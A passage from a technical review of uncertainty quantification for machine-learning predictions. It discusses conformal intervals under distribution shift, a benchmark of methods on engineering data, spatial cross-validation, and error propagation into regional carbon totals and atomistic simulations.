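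The same reasoning applies to forest plots. If a map has to work at new sites, the modeller should hold out complete sites, and the number of sites matters more than the number of trees. With 10 sites and many trees at each, Matlia and colleagues' bound guarantees an average coverage of only about 82% for a 90% target, provided each site has the same number of trees and the new site is exchangeable with the others. A single long time series contains only one complete case, so it needs conformal methods adapted to changing data.

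### Guaranteed but uninformative intervals

Matlia and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems such as power grids need coverage guarantees, which Bayesian networks and dropout do not provide. Uncorrected intervals can fall far short of their target coverage. Romano and colleagues cite a study in which the coverage of quantile networks with a 95% target ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

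Critics reply that an interval with guaranteed coverage may still be useless. A procedure that returns the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial example, in which a model predicts one whole distribution from another. The standard procedure returns every distribution within some distance of the prediction. This set has the guaranteed coverage, but there is no practical way to measure its size or draw uniform samples from it. Tran and colleagues instead describe each distribution by a finite list of coefficients, which gives a set with a computable volume, but the guarantee then applies to an approximation of the true distribution.

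Engineers who run a surrogate inside an optimiser need to know the error at the one design they are considering. *GeoQ* (Nguyen, Serino and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the known errors at the nearest calibration points, plus a learned allowance for how far away those points are. A separate score indicates when the calibration data contain nothing similar. Nguyen and colleagues rate conformal prediction as weak at detecting inputs outside its data and their own method as strong, but this rating is qualitative and not independent.

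A modeller can combine the two approaches. Conformal calibration can use any estimate of local error, including one based on nearby points, as long as enough exchangeable cases are left over for calibration. Calibration then corrects an estimate that is too small or too large on average, but the interval widths are informative only if the estimate is larger where the errors are larger. The interval score can show whether this is so, but coverage alone cannot, because constant-width intervals have the same coverage guarantee.

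## What happens when new data differ from the training data

The conformal guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, but scientists often need predictions for cases that are not. For example, a mapping team might predict tree heights in regions no forester has visited, or a power company might want to know how much its plant will produce in a heatwave hotter than any on record.

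### Changed inputs and changed relations

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same. The earlier 90% conformal interval of ± 4.9 m was calculated from equal numbers of trees in plantations and mixed forest, and the errors are larger in mixed forest. In a region where 90% of the trees grow in mixed forest, this interval contains only 83% of heights, although neither kind of forest has changed.

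Under conditional shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes, so the same satellite image corresponds to different tree heights. No method can detect this from the inputs alone. Suppose the trees in the training region average 20 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and images from a new region look exactly the same. The new trees might also average 20 m, or they might belong to another species and average 30 m. A method that uses only the training data and the new images receives the same information in both cases, so it must return the same interval. An interval from 15.1 to 24.9 m would contain 90% of heights in the first case and 5% in the second. A wider interval could cover both cases, but it would fail if the trees averaged 40 m.

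Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the training range. A method can detect that such inputs are new, but the training data contain no outcomes for them, so the data can't show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes still holds.

### A benchmark with three levels of shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. The first level is an ordinary random split. For the second, soft shift, the chance that a case joins the training data usually depends on a physical variable such as air temperature. It is 82% for a case one standard deviation below the average and 18% for a case one standard deviation above it, so the training and test data overlap but in different proportions. For the third, hard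 shift, the researchers trained and tested under different conditions:

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | strength | up to 28 days old | older than 28 days |
| Buildings | heating load | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | electrical output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht hulls | resistance in water | lower speeds for the hull's length | higher speeds |
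| Ship turbine | compressor decay | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | remaining life | compressor faults | compressor and fan faults |
| Air sensor | carbon monoxide | before 1 December 2004 | from 1 December 2004 |

The first five hard shifts are extrapolations. In the last two, the inputs mostly stay within the training range, but their relation to the outcome changes. For example, winter weather and ageing alter what the air sensor's readings mean.

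Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training data only and set the target coverage of the intervals to 95%. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with interval widths as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
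| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees with Gaussian output | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
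| Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted CQR (answered cases only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

With a random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only modestly, but most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup. On three datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shifted variable, so coverage tended to be lowest in the bands furthest from the training data.

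Under hard shift, coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. No method was reliably the best, but the study used only seven datasets and could have missed real differences.

Averaged over these 11 methods, coverage was 46% on the five extrapolations and 81% on the two datasets with a changed relation. Two datasets are too few to show that changed relations are less dangerous in general, and a relation can change by any amount. The failure on the air sensor also came without warning. The Gaussian process had good coverage on held-out hours from before December, but covered only 69% to 74% of outcomes in each month from December to March.

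### Why the intervals are too narrow

A fixed-width conformal interval reflects the errors on the calibration data and does not widen when errors grow. If predictions in a new region are 5 m too low and individual heights still scatter by 3 m, an interval of ± 4.9 m contains only 49% of the heights.

Tree-based models are especially prone to such errors because they predict a constant beyond the training range. On the building data, a quantile forest and CQR with boosted trees both predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4 kWh/m². Every tree-based method covered 2% to 4% of outcomes at 40% glazing, with or without conformal calibration.

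A Gaussian process's predictive distribution widens away from the training data, because the kernel values linking a new input to those data approach zero, leaving only the prior. In the earlier valley example, a 95% interval for a single tree at 10 km runs from about 9 to 31 m. But if the trees there average 35 m, the interval contains only 12% of them.

The kernel determines how fast the model returns to the prior, and it is hard to choose well using the training data. On the ship turbine, the intervals from a standard smooth kernel covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel by validation on training data cut coverage to 80%. On the building data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on validation data predicted improvements under soft shift (rank correlation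 0.40) but not under hard shift (0.04).

A deep ensemble's predictive distribution widens away from the training data only if its members happen to extrapolate differently. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on computer-aided engineering, points out that ensembles do not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. Suppose three networks fit a curve equally well, then continue beyond the data in straight lines that rise by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 m per step. Ten steps beyond the data, they predict rises of 9, 10 and 11 m, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m. If the true curve flattens and rises by only 2 m, the average prediction is 8 m too high.

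In the benchmark, the deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were still much too narrow. The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not always increase with its error, however. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of building an ensemble, each with 100 networks trained to predict energies and forces in forms of carbon such as graphite and diamond. Outside the training data, the spread often levelled off or even shrank as the errors grew.

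*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,375 tests on crystals and other materials, built by holding out clusters of similar materials or materials from sparsely sampled regions. None of the 12 networks compared was best in every test. The paper's preferred uncertainty measure correlated most strongly with errors in most tests, but a measure can correlate well with errors and still underestimate their size, as the deep ensemble shows.

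### Clustered samples and the accuracy of maps

Global maps of soils, plants and animals usually combine whatever field data exist. *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2022) describes how these data are concentrated in Europe and North America, and cluster around intensively studied sites there. Most places on the map are therefore much further from a sample than the samples are from each other.

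Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. In mapping, a random split often puts test plots close to training plots, which makes the test easier than predicting most of the map. Spatial cross-validation instead holds out whole geographic blocks or removes training data near each test point. The choice can change the result a great deal. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the cross-validation method.

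Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that holding out distant blocks tests a model on harder predictions than the map requires. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, drew 500 samples of 500 grid cells under each of three sampling designs, and trained a model on each sample. Random cross-validation estimated the map's error with almost no bias when the sampled cells were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. The two spatial cross-validation methods they tested overestimated the error under all three designs.

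Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the only sound way to test a map is with a new probability sample, in which every place has a known chance of selection. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error even if nearby places are alike. Meyer and Pebesma accept this but doubt that anyone will ever collect a random global sample of soil worms, for example. They argue that, without such a sample, the test predictions should resemble those needed for the map.

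Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with more sampling designs. They added a method that splits the data so that distances between test and training points match those between the map's pixels and the samples. This method estimated the error reliably whether the samples were random, biased or clustered. When all samples came from outside the mapped region, every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since random cross-validation suits random samples and holding out blocks suits predictions for distant places.

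Repeated measurements of one machine cause the same problem as clustered plots. Using jet-engine data, Lawal and colleagues compared calibration on whole engines with calibration on randomly chosen rows, which splits each engine's measurements between the training and calibration sets. Using random rows cut split conformal's coverage on new engines from 96% to 90%, even when the type of fault did not change.

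### The area of applicability

An average error for a whole map does not show where the map fails. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking an "area of applicability", within which the cross-validation error should hold on average. They rescale each input, multiply it by its importance in the model, and calculate for each pixel:

dissimilarity index = (distance to the nearest training point) / (average distance between training points)

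The distances are between input values, not between places on the ground. If the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 2.46/2.29, or 1.07. The pixel lies outside the area if its index exceeds a threshold. That threshold is based on the indices of the training points, each calculated from the distance to the nearest training point in another cross-validation fold. Meyer and Pebesma first set the threshold at the 95% quantile of these indices. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package for checking spatial models, their later version uses the 75% quantile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

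One test used a simulated variable between 0 and 1 across Europe and a random forest trained on 50 places. The cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, but the spread among the forest's trees did not match the pattern of errors.

The area where an error estimate applies also depends on the kind of cross-validation. With 500 training points in 50 clusters, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, close to the true error of 0.024 within the small area where that estimate applied. Leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039, close to the true error of 0.043 over a much larger area.

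These tests favour the method because the simulated variable depended only on known inputs. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error when the inputs explain less of the outcome. A single isolated training point can make nearby pixels seem similar to the training data, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold. Neither measure can detect a conditional shift, since both use only the inputs.

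### Weighting the calibration data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a modeller can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the density ratio:

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the calibration data)

In the region with 90% mixed forest, a calibration tree from mixed forest gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and one from a plantation gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These weights raise the 90% quantile of the errors from 4.9 m to about 6.0 m, and the wider interval restores 90% coverage on average over the region.

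Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new region but not their outcomes. The modeller can train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested ordinary and weighted prediction intervals on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers shifted the mix of inputs. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

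Weighting reduces the calibration set's effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². With 50 trees from each kind of forest, it is 61 instead of 100, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with weights of up to 21, where bounds based on the largest weight effectively divide the calibration set's size by 21.

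The guarantee holds only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, every kind of new input had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, and the weights are correct.

### Declining to predict

Weighted conformal prediction can respond to unfamiliar inputs by giving no finite interval. The new case has its own share of the total weight:

share = w(x) / (sum of the calibration weights + w(x))

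A new tree's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the new tree has more than 10% of the total weight, no finite interval can have 90% of the weight, and the method abstains. For example, if one of 100 calibration trees belongs to a rare forest type that makes up half of the new region, that type has a weight of 50 and the calibration weights add up to 100. A new tree of this type then has 50/150, or 33%, of the total weight, so the method abstains.

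In the benchmark, weighted CQR abstained on 98% of cases in the five extrapolations. It also abstained often under soft shift when the effective sample size was small. For example, it abstained on 76% of yacht cases, where that size was 7. Better weights would not have reduced abstention, which rose slightly, from 26% to 28%, when Lawal and colleagues used the true weights on the six datasets where they could calculate them.

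A method that abstains on some cases can still be wrong on the rest. Under hard shift, weighted CQR gave intervals for only 3% of the concrete cases, about eight per run, and those intervals contained the true value 67% of the time. It gave intervals for 63% of the jet-engine cases, with 97% coverage, and for 32% of the air-sensor cases, with 95% coverage. No guarantee applied to either dataset, however, because the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. Abstention based on inputs alone is safe only if that relation stays the same. Users also need a plan for the cases without intervals, such as a larger safety margin or a new measurement.

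### Using outcomes from the new setting

Measured outcomes from the new setting can correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, as well as for changed inputs. To recalibrate locally, a modeller applies the usual conformal procedure to a sample from the new region. If the map there is 5 m too low on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 m, nine measured trees are enough for a 90% interval, but its half-width will average about 9.5 m. With 100 trees, the modeller could use half to estimate the bias and half to calibrate, which gives an interval of about ±5 m. The measured trees must be exchangeable with the rest of the region's trees, so measuring only those near roads could give misleading intervals.

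Local data might also help correct the deep ensemble's intervals, which were too narrow but usually wider where errors were larger. Lawal and colleagues suggest rescaling the intervals using errors from the new setting, but they did not test this.

When outcomes keep arriving, the modeller can adjust the intervals continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the nominal miss rate α_t after each outcome:

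α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and miss_t is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α_t by 0.0005.

The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data because α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so its adjustments must balance out over time. It stays within these bounds because the interval becomes infinite when α_t is negative and empty when α_t exceeds 1. Gibbs and Candès found that coverage of daily stock-market volatility over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, including through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed conformal intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

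The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With these settings, the average miss rate after T outcomes is within 181/T of the target. The bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 points after 10,000, which is about 14 months of hourly sensor readings. A step size of 0.05 would tighten the bound almost tenfold, but starting from α_t = 0.1, three misses in a row would make the next interval infinite. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a version that adapts to changes in the size of the shift. Both versions need outcomes soon after each prediction, which are available for an air sensor next to a reference instrument but not for a map of unvisited forest.

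## Carrying uncertainty into derived quantities and totals

A predicted tree height is often only an intermediate result. A landowner who sells carbon credits needs to know the total tonnes of carbon on a property, which has to be calculated from thousands of predicted heights. The error in that total depends on the errors in the inputs, how sensitive the calculation is to each one, and how strongly the errors are correlated.

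### The first-order error formula

Suppose Q = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), where the inputs have standard deviations σᵢ and correlations ρᵢⱼ. Over a small enough range a smooth function is almost straight, so a small error in one input changes Q by that error times the slope. Combining these effects gives:

variance of Q ≈ Σ (∂g/∂xᵢ)² σᵢ² + 2 Σ (∂g/∂xᵢ)(∂g/∂xⱼ) ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over pairs of different inputs. For example, the volume of a tree trunk is roughly proportional to its diameter squared times its height. If the diameter has a 5% error and the height a 10% error, the volume has a 14% error when the errors are independent, 17% when their correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is −0.5.

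Correlation between errors matters most for differences, because shared errors cancel. *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments From Airborne LiDAR* (Bermudez, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the carbon in mapped trees in part of southern Ontario rose from 811,000 tonnes in 2018 to 850,000 in 2023. Suppose each total has a standard error of 5%. The gain of 39,000 tonnes then has a standard error of 59,000 tonnes if the errors in the two years are independent, but only 19,000 if their correlation is 0.9.

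The formula is less accurate when g curves noticeably over the likely range of an input. An example is the cubic formula for wind power, applied to the earlier forecast of 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. For a normal forecast and air of ordinary density, the results in watts per square metre are:

| | First-order formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 314 | 372 |
| Standard deviation | 235 | 264 |
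| 95% interval | −147 to 775 | 42 to 1,037 |

Jensen's inequality again explains the gap between the means. The interval is worse, because it includes negative power and its upper end is far below the power that the strongest likely winds would produce.

The formula fails at a peak, where the slope is zero. Suppose an organism's growth rate is 1 − (T − 26)²/100, where T is the temperature in °C, with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives a standard deviation of zero for the growth rate, but the true value is 0.13.

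### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo propagation avoids slopes altogether:

1. Draw one value of every uncertain input from their joint distribution, so that correlated inputs vary together.
2. Run the calculation with these values and save the result.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Treat the saved results as a sample from the distribution of Q, and read off its mean, quantiles or the share above a threshold.

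The method works for curved functions and for functions with kinks, such as a turbine's output, which levels off at its rated capacity. With N independent runs, the standard error of the estimated mean is the standard deviation of Q divided by √N, regardless of the number of inputs. After 1,000 runs, an estimated probability of 10% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

Heuvelink, Brus and Reinds point out in *Accounting for spatial sampling effects in regional uncertainty propagation analysis* that regional studies usually have to aggregate the model's output to a larger area. Each run then needs a complete map of inputs, with realistic correlations between places. The modeller runs the calculation at every location, adds up the results for the region and saves the total. As with weather ensembles, each total has to use values from a single run.

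### Separate loops for variable and unknown inputs

Suppose the heights of the trees in a stand vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3 m. The average is also uncertain, with a best estimate of 20 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. A forester wants to know how many of the stand's 1,000 trees are taller than 25 m.

Drawing a new average height for each tree gives every tree an 8.3% chance of exceeding 25 m. Treating the 1,000 trees as independent then gives an expected count of 83 trees above 25 m, with a 95% interval from about 66 to 100. This interval is far too narrow because all the trees share the same unknown average height.

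Nested sampling uses two loops. The outer loop draws a possible average, which is the epistemic part. The inner loop draws 1,000 trees around that average, which is the aleatoric part, and counts those above 25 m. If the average is 20 m, the count is about 48. At the ends of the 95% interval for the average, the count is one or two trees (at 16.1 m) and about 360 (at 23.9 m). The mean count over all outer draws is still 83, so a single loop is enough to estimate the expected count or the chance that a randomly chosen tree exceeds 25 m.

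Running a thousand inner draws for each of a thousand outer draws takes a million evaluations, and that computing time is one reason to use a fast surrogate.

Sometimes no single distribution for the unknown input is justified. An expert might be sure that the average height is between 18 and 22 m but have no view on which values are more likely. A uniform distribution would add information the expert did not give. A probability box instead sets a lower and an upper bound on the cumulative probability at every height. The modeller replaces the outer loop with a search for the averages that give the lowest and highest probabilities. Here those averages are 18 and 22 m, so the chance that a tree exceeds 25 m is between 1% and 16%.

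The choice matters more when a calculation combines several unknowns. Suppose ten surveys each have a constant error somewhere between −2 and +2 m. If we model the errors as independent and uniformly distributed, the 95% interval for their average is ±0.7 m. But if all ten surveys used the same faulty sensor, the average error could be the full 2 m. A probability box built without assumptions about dependence allows for this, but its bounds can be too wide to settle a decision.

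### From a satellite image to the carbon in one pixel

The Atlantic Forest map described earlier estimates carbon in several steps. A network predicts canopy height from optical images, radar and elevation data. A curve then converts height into carbon per hectare, a separate land-cover map determines which pixels count as forest, and a sum over those pixels gives the regional total. The researchers fitted the curve to 124 field plots. They calculated the biomass of each tree in those plots with a published equation, rather than by weighing it, and assumed that 47% of the biomass was carbon.

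*Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* distinguishes three sources of error in the carbon estimate for a single 30 m pixel: the two coefficients of the curve relating height to carbon, the scatter of individual stands around that curve, and the predicted height. The published standard errors include only the first two sources. For a canopy 20 m tall, the curve gives about 123 tonnes of carbon per hectare, with a published standard error of 34.4 tonnes.

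The first-order formula gives the missing part, and it works well here because the curve is nearly straight over a few metres. At 20 m the curve rises by about 10.1 tonnes per metre of height, so the typical height error of 2.58 m contributes an error of about 26 tonnes. Since variances add, the combined standard error is √(34.4² + 26²), or about 43 tonnes. The published figure therefore leaves out more than a third of the variance.

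The researchers left out height error for two reasons. It varies with height and region, so no single value suits every pixel. It also includes the underestimation of tall canopy, which does not average out over an area. They describe the published standard errors as lower bounds and supply the formula so that users can add a height error for their own region.

Another way to measure one step's contribution is to replace its output with better data. Bermudez and colleagues estimated each tree's biomass from its height and crown area. R² was 0.609 with crown measurements from a city's tree inventory and 0.570 with crowns that an algorithm had outlined. The unexplained share of the variance was therefore 39.1% with the inventory's measurements and 43.0% with the algorithm's outlines, so about nine-tenths of it was present even with the better data. This suggests that the outlines are not the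 dominant remaining source of uncertainty, although Bermudez and colleagues say they are.

### Why a map of standard errors cannot give a total's error

Many maps come with a second map that shows the standard error of each pixel. This is not enough information to calculate the error in a total or an average. If n pixels each have a standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, then:

variance of the mean = σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ]

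For pixels with a standard deviation of 30 tonnes per hectare, the error in the mean is:

| Correlation between pixels | 100 pixels | 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

All eight cases have the same map of standard errors. With a correlation of 0.3, using a hundred times as many pixels barely reduces the error, because the part of the error that the pixels share never averages out.

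Errors in neighbouring pixels of the Atlantic Forest map are strongly correlated. Averaging nine 10 m pixels into one 30 m pixel reduced the typical height error from 3.05 to 2.58 m. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 1.0 m. By the formula above, the smaller reduction implies an average correlation of about 0.68 within each group of nine.

Wadoux and Heuvelink (2025), in *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty of spatial averages*, found that many high-impact publications simply averaged or added the pixels' standard deviations or variances. Averaging standard deviations is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated, and adding variances is correct only if they are uncorrelated. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of mapping guidelines, extends the warning to categorical maps, where the total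 area of cropland or deforestation is also a sum over pixels and misclassified pixels also occur in clusters.

Correlation usually weakens with distance, so its effect depends on the size of the area. The variance of a mean is the average of σᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. A map of a million pixels has about half a trillion different pairs, but a random sample of them is enough to estimate the average.

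Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, used Monte Carlo integration to estimate the uncertainty of regional figures from a biomass map of western Africa. That uncertainty was small because the map's errors were only weakly correlated. The correlation has to be estimated from data, since assuming a high value can be as wrong as assuming zero.

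### Forest parcels in New York State

In *From Pixels to Parcels*, Johnson, Domke and colleagues (2024) estimated the error in average biomass for 2,224 New York State land parcels ranging from less than an acre to 5,000 acres (about 2,000 hectares). Their model combines three machine-learning methods and predicts biomass for each 30 m pixel from satellite images, climate and terrain. They trained it on plots from the US national forest inventory.

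The first part of the error comes from the model and its data. Johnson and colleagues repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

1. Draw a new set of inventory plots at random from the original set, with replacement.
2. Add random errors to the tree measurements and to the equations that convert them into biomass.
3. Shift each plot's recorded position by a random distance, typically several metres.
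4. Refit the whole model and predict every pixel in every parcel.
5. Randomly change some pixels' land-cover class, at rates that match the land-cover map's known accuracy, and set the biomass of non-forest pixels to zero.
6. Average the pixels in each parcel.

A parcel's bootstrap variance is the variance of its 1,000 averages. Taking the variance after averaging means that the result includes any error a refitted model makes across a whole parcel.

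The second part is the residual error, which remains because forests that look alike to the model have different amounts of biomass. For a parcel with N pixels it is:

residual variance = (1/N²) [Σ σᵢ² + Σ σᵢ σⱼ ρᵢⱼ]

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different pixels. Johnson and colleagues estimated σᵢ as a function of predicted biomass, using 545 held-out plots. The plots, at most one per 2,400 hectares, were too far apart to show how errors at nearby pixels are related, so the researchers compared their map at 500,000 random pixels with a more accurate one made from airborne laser measurements.

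They summarised these differences with a semivariogram, which gives half the average squared difference between the errors at two pixels a given distance apart. It rose from 199 for neighbouring pixels to a ceiling of 1,253 at about 1,025 m. The correlation between errors is (ceiling − semivariogram)/ceiling, so it was about 0.84 for neighbours and zero beyond roughly a kilometre. A square parcel of 100 acres is about 640 m across, so all of its roughly 450 pixels lie within a kilometre of one another.

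The total variance is the sum of the two parts. Johnson and colleagues separated the sources by repeating the 1,000 refits with one source held fixed and subtracting the result.

| Source of error | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|
| Residual error | largest for parcels up to 2,500 acres |
| Choice of training plots | largest only for parcels of 2,500 to 5,000 acres |
| Land-cover map | at least 20% in parcels with less than a fifth forest, and small in most others |
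| Tree measurements, biomass equations and plot positions | less than 10% in every group |

Removing the spatial correlation from the calculation reduced the estimated total variance by 38% to 81%, depending on parcel size. Treating the residuals as independent would therefore make the standard errors 21% to 56% too low. Doubling the distances between pixels, which weakens the correlation, reduced the variance by 16% to 48%.

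Most parcels had a standard error of at most 25% of their estimated biomass, but for about 7% of parcels it was more than 50%. Johnson and colleagues also fitted a simple equation that predicts a parcel's standard error from its biomass density, area, perimeter and forest cover. The equation had an R² of 0.93 on held-out parcels. According to its coefficients, doubling a parcel's area without changing its shape reduces the standard error by about 15%. If the errors were independent, the reduction would be 29%.

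The share for tree measurements and biomass equations is small partly because Johnson and colleagues assumed that these errors could be drawn separately for each tree. The errors therefore mostly cancel, falling from 35% for a typical tree to 7% for a typical plot. An equation error shared by every tree of a species would not cancel in this way. The paper cites another study in which errors in the reference data made up 75% of the uncertainty for an area of about 5,000 km².

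The abstract describes the study as the first of its kind to include all four types of uncertainty, but according to the limitations section, it omits errors in the satellite images. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the residuals come from comparing finished predictions with field plots and so include some of the effect of those errors. The study also does not check its standard errors against measured biomass for whole parcels, which is a bigger gap. It shows how strongly the estimates depend on spatial correlation, but not whether intervals built from them have the right coverage.

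### The Atlantic Forest total

The Atlantic Forest map gives a total of 1,944 million tonnes of carbon in 28.3 million hectares of forest, with a standard error of about 68 million tonnes, or 3.5%. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty in the curve's two coefficients. An error in the coefficients shifts every pixel in the same direction, so the researchers correctly warn users not to add up the pixel variances as if the pixel errors were independent.

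They treat the scatter of stands around the curve as independent between pixels. This scatter accounts for 97.3% of the variance of the pixels, but if it is independent, it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the total. For the whole region, the assumption is probably harmless if the correlation extends only about a kilometre, as in New York.

Whether the scatter is independent between pixels matters a great deal for smaller areas. The project also publishes averages for cells about 1 km wide, which contain up to about 950 pixels. For a cell entirely covered by forest 20 m tall, averaging independent scatter reduces it from 34 to about 1 tonne per hectare, and uncertainty in the coefficients brings the total error to roughly 6. If the scatter had an average correlation of 0.3 within the cell, it alone would contribute about 19 tonnes per hectare.

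The project's own plots suggest such a correlation. At the same height, old conserved forest has 12.5 tonnes per hectare more carbon than the curve predicts, and planted restoration forest has 3.6 tonnes less. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same kind of forest, so they tend to share this error.

The 3.5% also leaves out errors in predicted height. At one of three test sites, in Santa Catarina, the map was 2.1 m too high on average. For a forest of that site's average height, the curve turns this into about 20% too much carbon. Some of the difference may be real growth, since the laser survey predates the map by seven years. At the other two sites the map was 0.3 and 1.5 m too low, so the errors may partly cancel across the region, but three sites are too few to tell by how much.

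Two more sources of uncertainty could shift the whole total. Of the 124 plots used for the curve, 114 are in São Paulo state, and a different definition of forest would change which pixels count. The researchers recommend reporting the uncertainty of the forest mask separately. The figure of 68 million tonnes is best read as a lower bound on the total's standard error.

### Dependent outputs in atomistic simulation

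Correlated errors also matter when a calculation combines several outputs of one model. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied this with silicon crystals in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*. They used a Gaussian process to replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations of a crystal's energy, the forces on its atoms and its internal stresses.

Researchers use these outputs to calculate elastic constants, which describe how stiff a crystal is. One approach is to deform the crystal slightly and see how its energy E changes. A basic version of the calculation is:

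(E(+h) − 2E(0) + E(−h)) / h²

Here h is the size of the deformation. If the three energies have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the result has an error of 2.4σ/h², so halving h makes the error four times as large. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, the error in the result is only a tenth as large, because the errors mostly cancel. Separate intervals for the three energies don't capture this cancellation.

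Fisher and colleagues therefore calibrate all the outputs together, using a conformal score that takes the covariance matrix Σ predicted by the Gaussian process into account:

score = √[(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) / d]

Here y contains the d true outputs and μ the predicted ones. The usual conformal procedure then gives an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where errors tend to occur together. A linear calculation, such as a difference, turns this ellipsoid into another by an exact formula, without sampling. If the true outputs are inside the first ellipsoid, the derived quantities are inside the second, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the derived quantities.

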